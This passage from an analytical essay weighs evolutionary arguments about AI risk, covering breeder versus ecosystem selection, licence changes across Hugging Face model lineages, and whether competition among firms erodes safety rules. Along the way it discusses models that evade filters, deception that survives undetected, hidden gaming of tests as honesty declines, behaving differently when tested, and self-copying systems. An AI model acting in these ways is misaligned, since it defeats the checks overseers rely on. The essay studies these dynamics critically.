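In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. Like Boudry and Friederich, they think ecosystem scenarios are more dangerous, but they doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals.

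Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might affect whether people can control them, whereas the traits farmers select for, such as milk yield in cattle and stalk size in maize, hardly do. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control. That comparison seems weak because chess is one of the few tasks where the proxy reward and the true reward are the same. The program is rewarded for winning by legal moves, which is exactly what the designer wants, so a stronger program has nothing to circumvent.

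The three scientists also object that many people select among open-weight models, some for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that varied aims make it less likely that one type will take over. He adds that if someone breeds a harmful system on purpose, the harm comes from human intentions. This is a fair point about blame, but filters can still fail because users prefer models that evade them.

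Boudry argues that deceiving people lowers a model's chances because developers retrain models that deceive. This is true of deception that developers detect. Boudry and Friederich argued earlier that deception could evolve gradually only if it increased over many generations without developers ever responding. Hidden gaming in the first table increases in a similar way, but only because the example assumes that the checks never improve.

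In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that breeders judge AI systems by their outward behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a model that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure, but would fail about 100 times in 10 million uses.

Testing therefore selects only weakly against such faults, but this does not mean that anything selects for them. To argue that something does, Müller and colleagues rely on a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which would make less controllable systems more attractive to users. They assert this trade-off in their short reply without measuring it. They also cite experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves, an ability that could eventually make breeders unnecessary.

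In their April paper, they write that any control of an evolving AI that is not completely effective "will select for the capability to circumvent the control". Boudry quotes this passage and agrees with it for AI systems that reproduce in the wild, though he expects a lasting arms race, as with computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe.

The claim fits that setting well, because a self-copying program, like a cotton pest, has no way to thrive that people would accept. It fits less well where a developer controls reproduction and can reward models for complying.

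In practice, a given system may be hard to place in either category. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how readily the whole system around a model could evolve, as well as the model's abilities and biases. One obvious measure would be the share of copies that a person approves.

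### Licences along lines of descent

Open-weight models leave a public record of who modified what. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing them. They treated a modified model as the child of the model it was made from, and its description on the platform as a kind of DNA.

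Child models had a different licence from their parent in 15% of 320,065 cases. Of these changes, 84% followed a single ordering of the 20 most common licences, which runs broadly from restrictive or commercial ones to permissive ones and ones that require derivatives to stay open. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the same terms. Gemma's children most often switched to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which have no such rules. Laufer and colleagues note that some of these changes may breach the original terms, and suggest that pressure for openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

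This looks like the erosion of a constraint, but it may not involve selection at all. The Price equation, a general description of evolutionary change, separates the possibilities:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the number of children a model has, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection and is positive if models with more of the trait have more children. The second measures how children differ from their own parents.

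Suppose 60% of models have a restrictive licence and all models have the same number of children. If a fifth of the restrictive models' children drop the restriction and 2% of the others' children add one, the restrictive share falls to 49% in one generation without selection. If restrictive models instead have twice as many children as the others, the share stays at about 60%, because selection adds 15 percentage points and licence changes between parent and child remove almost as many.

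Laufer and colleagues measured changes between parent and child models but did not test whether models with looser licences have more children, so their result concerns the second term. Some evidence suggests that the first term may work in the opposite direction. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that licences allowing open use are losing their share of downloads on Hugging Face, mainly to licences with acceptable-use policies. Both findings can be true if the most popular models carry restrictions that many people drop when they upload a modified version. Users probably choose those models for their abilities, in which case the restrictions spread only because the models do.

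Other results also suggest that directed change matters more in AI models than in biology. Laufer and colleagues found that the descriptions of two models modified from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent's. Random changes would produce the reverse, so people who modify the same model tend to make similar changes. This weakens Boudry's argument that many independent breeders will change models in different ways.

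Some of these changes may be little more than habit. On average, the parent's documentation is about twice as long as the child's, and about 30% of modified models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. An uploader who accepts a default licence has not deliberately rejected the original terms. Changes to the platform may also have affected what people record.

The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, as a favoured variant does in the selection formulas, but this is weak evidence of selection because almost anything that spreads through a network grows this way. Selection has also had little time to accumulate changes in the models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with two or more rounds of modification account for only 7% of downloads.

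A licence restricts what people may do with a model, and changing the licence does not change how the model behaves. The data therefore show that written rules can weaken as people copy models. To find out whether trained restraints weaken too, researchers would have to test parent and child models on the same harmful requests, then check whether the less restrained children had more descendants.

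### When a firm relaxes a rule

Selection among firms occurs when companies without a safety rule grow at the expense of companies that keep it. This differs from a company dropping the rule, which may have just changed its mind. The Price equation also applies to selection among firms, with firms in place of models and growth in place of offspring.

Selection among firms is usually slow. Suppose a strict firm and a lax one start with equal shares of a market, and the lax one grows 5% faster each quarter. The lax firm would take about three and a half years to reach twice the strict firm's share. The strict firm's managers, however, could abandon their rule in an afternoon. If a whole industry loosened its rules within a few months, the likely cause would be managers changing their policies and copying other firms, unless strict firms had also lost most of their customers in that time.

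Hendrycks could reply that the managers gave up the rule because they feared losing customers, and competition can act this way before any firm has lost anything. But supporting that explanation would take evidence that firms relax their rules more often when a laxer rival is gaining on them. Figures on which firms grew are the evidence needed for selection.

Deliberate choice can also produce circumvention that looks evolved. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Ofria's digital organisms evolved a similar response through mutation and selection, slowing their replication only when tested. Volkswagen's engineers designed the cars to behave this way, and a court can hold them responsible. Bryson (2025) raises a similar concern in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objecting to biological metaphors for engineered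 systems because the power to engineer brings a different kind of responsibility from the one people have towards evolution.

The evidence on how competition affects AI developers' constraints is mixed and mostly indirect. Hendrycks points to the move from early programs with readable rules to neural networks that their developers cannot fully explain. Developers gave up that transparency because the networks performed better, so the loss may be a side effect of selection for ability. But Boudry cites the analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, and that models now score better on alignment tests.

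We would expect scores to rise if competition were strengthening constraints, but also if developers were selecting models that do well on the tests. The second happens in the first table, where the pass rate kept rising after honesty had begun to decline. Independent tests that no developer uses to choose its models would be better evidence.

A decision to withhold a model on safety grounds shows that a constraint can survive commercial pressure at least once, and that the developer was willing to accept the commercial consequences. It does not show whether competition puts developers who do this at a disadvantage. To learn that, we would have to track how many customers stayed, how many left for a rival, and whether the developer applied the same standard to its next model.
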